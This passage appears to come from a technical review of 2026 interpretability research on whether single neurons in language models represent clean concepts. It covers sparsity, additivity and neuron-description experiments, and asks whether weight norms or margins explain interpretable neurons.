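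Having plenty of neurons does not guarantee that each one responds to a single feature either. The cat-or-car neuron is optimal even in an infinitely wide network, because sharing a neuron between the two features lowers the norm.

### Neurons in trained language models

Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding. Cammarata recalls that, in the same year, the median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and about 1.7% of neurons in an OpenAI project counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to rewrite a model's activations in terms of a longer list of features.

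Several results from 2026 are much more favourable to neurons. Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron's strong activations concern the *Titanic*, and its weak ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines.

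Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures by gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron could mistake what it detects for an arbitrary combination.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant computational role, though some had mixed roles.

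Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and tested them on a separate model. From a description alone, that model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It also predicted strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. This is a stricter test of the descriptions than a person's impression that a neuron looks sensible.

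Anthropic's November 2026 work looks at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

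In one example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but has the same effect on the output in both cases. In the terms of a two-layer network, its input weights appear to mix several features while its output weights appear to represent one, so the number of features counted depends on which weights one examines.

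The evidence on separability is less favourable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons represent related concepts. Each neuron's contribution may be readable, but deleting a single neuron usually doesn't delete a fact. The follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), explains that an MLP neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the contributions add up there. Later layers then process the sum, and their response to two contributions together can differ from the sum of their responses to each.

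Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives an extreme example of additivity failing with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer a language model towards one task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated task. Another vector steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, they show that additivity can fail badly, but not how often it fails for ordinary neurons.

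### Few neurons per token

The sparsity in these experiments is per token, meaning that few neurons matter for any one input. The theorems instead limit the number of directions in the whole network. Neither kind of sparsity implies the other. In the earlier example with 100 orthogonal inputs, the optimal network has only two directions, and each is active on half the inputs. A lookup table with a neuron for every input has 100 directions, and each is active on only one input.

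inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how per-token sparsity changes with size in 23 open models. For each model, the test measured how many of the strongest neurons must stay on to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest model has 36 times as many neurons, however, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models. Even if every one of these neurons had a clear meaning, a complete account of a single prediction would be very long.

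The share of neurons a model needs also depends on which neurons are counted. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues left untouched an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert and ranked all active neurons together, the model needed about 12% of them, compared with 7.8% in the original experiment. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens into groups before they reach the neurons.

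The list needed to explain a particular behaviour may be much shorter. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features as units for finding circuits, the parts of a model that cause a given behaviour. They found that neurons give equally sparse descriptions.

Some disagreement remains about how cleanly single neurons represent concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept consistently respond to others, typically at different activation strengths. This fits the finding of Tigges and colleagues that strong activations are easier to describe than weak ones. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results rest on, and whether they would hold for nonsense, jailbreaks or patterns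 that a model has to learn from the prompt. Descriptions that work only on familiar text would be of little use for anticipating unexpected behaviour.

### Whether the margin or the norm is the cause

Neither Cammarata's results nor those of Shone and Dunlap are evidence that maximizing a margin or minimizing a norm makes neurons clean. Shone and Dunlap intervened on models that had finished training. Cammarata changed how a network trains, but did so by changing its architecture. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. One could test the effect of the norm by training the same architecture with different weight penalties and comparing the neurons.

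The margin theorems are an unlikely explanation. They describe what happens once the loss is close to zero, and a language model's loss on new text cannot get that low because the next word is often unpredictable.

Weight decay could still contribute, but theory does not give a clear prediction. Many current models, including the one that Tigges and colleagues studied, use SwiGLU neurons. Each neuron computes two responses to the input, passes one through a smooth relative of the ReLU, multiplies the two together, and then multiplies the result by a vector of output weights. If we treat the smooth function as a ReLU, such a neuron is homogeneous of order 3, like a squared ReLU neuron, so a squared penalty should favour fewer active neurons for the same reason. But developers usually train language models with AdamW, whose known limit for smooth networks involves a different norm, the size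 of the largest single weight, which favours keeping every neuron active.
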